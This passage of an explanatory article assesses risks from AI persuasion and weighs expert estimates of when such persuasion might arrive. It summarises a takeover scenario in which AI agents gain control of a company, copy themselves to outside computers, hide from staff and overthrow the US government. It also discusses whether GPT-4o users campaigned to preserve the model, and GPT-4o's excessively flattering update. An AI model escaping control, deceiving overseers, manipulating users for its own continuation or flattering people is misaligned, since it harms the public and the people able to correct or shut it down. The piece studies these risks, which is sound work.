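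Persuasion could also do lasting damage without any takeover. Linch worries that it could leave people with false beliefs just when they have to make difficult decisions about AI. Barnes describes a world where AI helps ideologies keep their followers so well that groups can no longer cooperate, or an authoritarian government becomes permanent. But Barnes also notes that most past fears of this kind turned out to be wrong. Tadepalli found no sign of AI persuasion in the results of the 2026 midterms.

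### Which ability comes first

Defences against persuasion matter most if AI becomes very persuasive before it can seize control by other means. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would achieve superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. Between the two, a dangerous system would have to act mainly through people.

Barnes gives a reason to think Altman could be right, which is that developers can train persuasion on short conversations with quick feedback. For $100 million, they could pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute chats and then report their opinions. Training an AI to carry out plans that take months is much harder.

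Even so, Barnes thought it fairly unlikely that highly persuasive AI would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes estimated the chance at 30% for an influential companion, 30% for a trusted assistant, and 15% for the most demanding case, an AI that about half of people would trust above their other sources even after a warning that it might be lying. Barnes called all three numbers "very made-up".

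Linch has also become somewhat more doubtful that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research, and now leans towards treating a pause in AI development as the higher priority. The December article includes a note that Linch wrote most of it before recent reports that AI was greatly accelerating AI research.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks superhuman AI could come very soon. In an interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and overthrow the US government.

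The agents in this scenario already work on the company's computers, so at the start they don't need to persuade anyone to give them access. Training the public to resist manipulation would do little to stop them. But they would still have to keep the company's staff from noticing, and they would face the soldiers and offline equipment that Steckler describes if they tried to overthrow the government.

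Barnes judged persuasion, as a separate problem, to be about a tenth as large as the standard scenarios in which AI escapes human control. But Barnes suggested that about a quarter of those scenarios would involve society-wide persuasion, and that almost all would involve some deception. If that is roughly right, protection from a deceptive AI matters most for the few people who can still switch it off.

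### What GPT-4o's users did

The closest real example of people acting on behalf of an AI is the campaign to save GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored access for paying users within days, but withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. Some users also tried to preserve personas, characters that had developed in their conversations with the model, by sharing prompts and texts online that were meant to recreate them in other chats and other models.

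This appears to fit the recruitment argument, since people organised without pay, got a company to change its decision for about six months, and helped the personas outlast the model. But nobody has shown that GPT-4o intended any of it. Customers often complain when a company discontinues a product they love, and television viewers campaign to save cancelled series. A persona can spread because people like it, without the model planning it.

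The attachment may have come partly from how OpenAI trained the model. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Barnes had warned four years earlier that training on simple customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. People will defend a system that pleases them even if it has no goal of staying in use.

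To distinguish recruitment from loyalty, researchers would need a representative sample of the conversations. They could check how often the model suggested campaigning or sharing a persona before the user mentioned it. Posts that users chose to publish aren't representative, because people share the most striking conversations.

When OpenAI announced the withdrawal, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still mean several hundred thousand people, far more than the few hundred accomplices that a recruitment plan might need. But the campaigners asked for something cheap and legal from a company that earns money by pleasing its customers. Most of them would presumably have refused to break into a server for the model, and few would have known how. The campaign also could not succeed unless OpenAI agreed, and the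 second time it did not.
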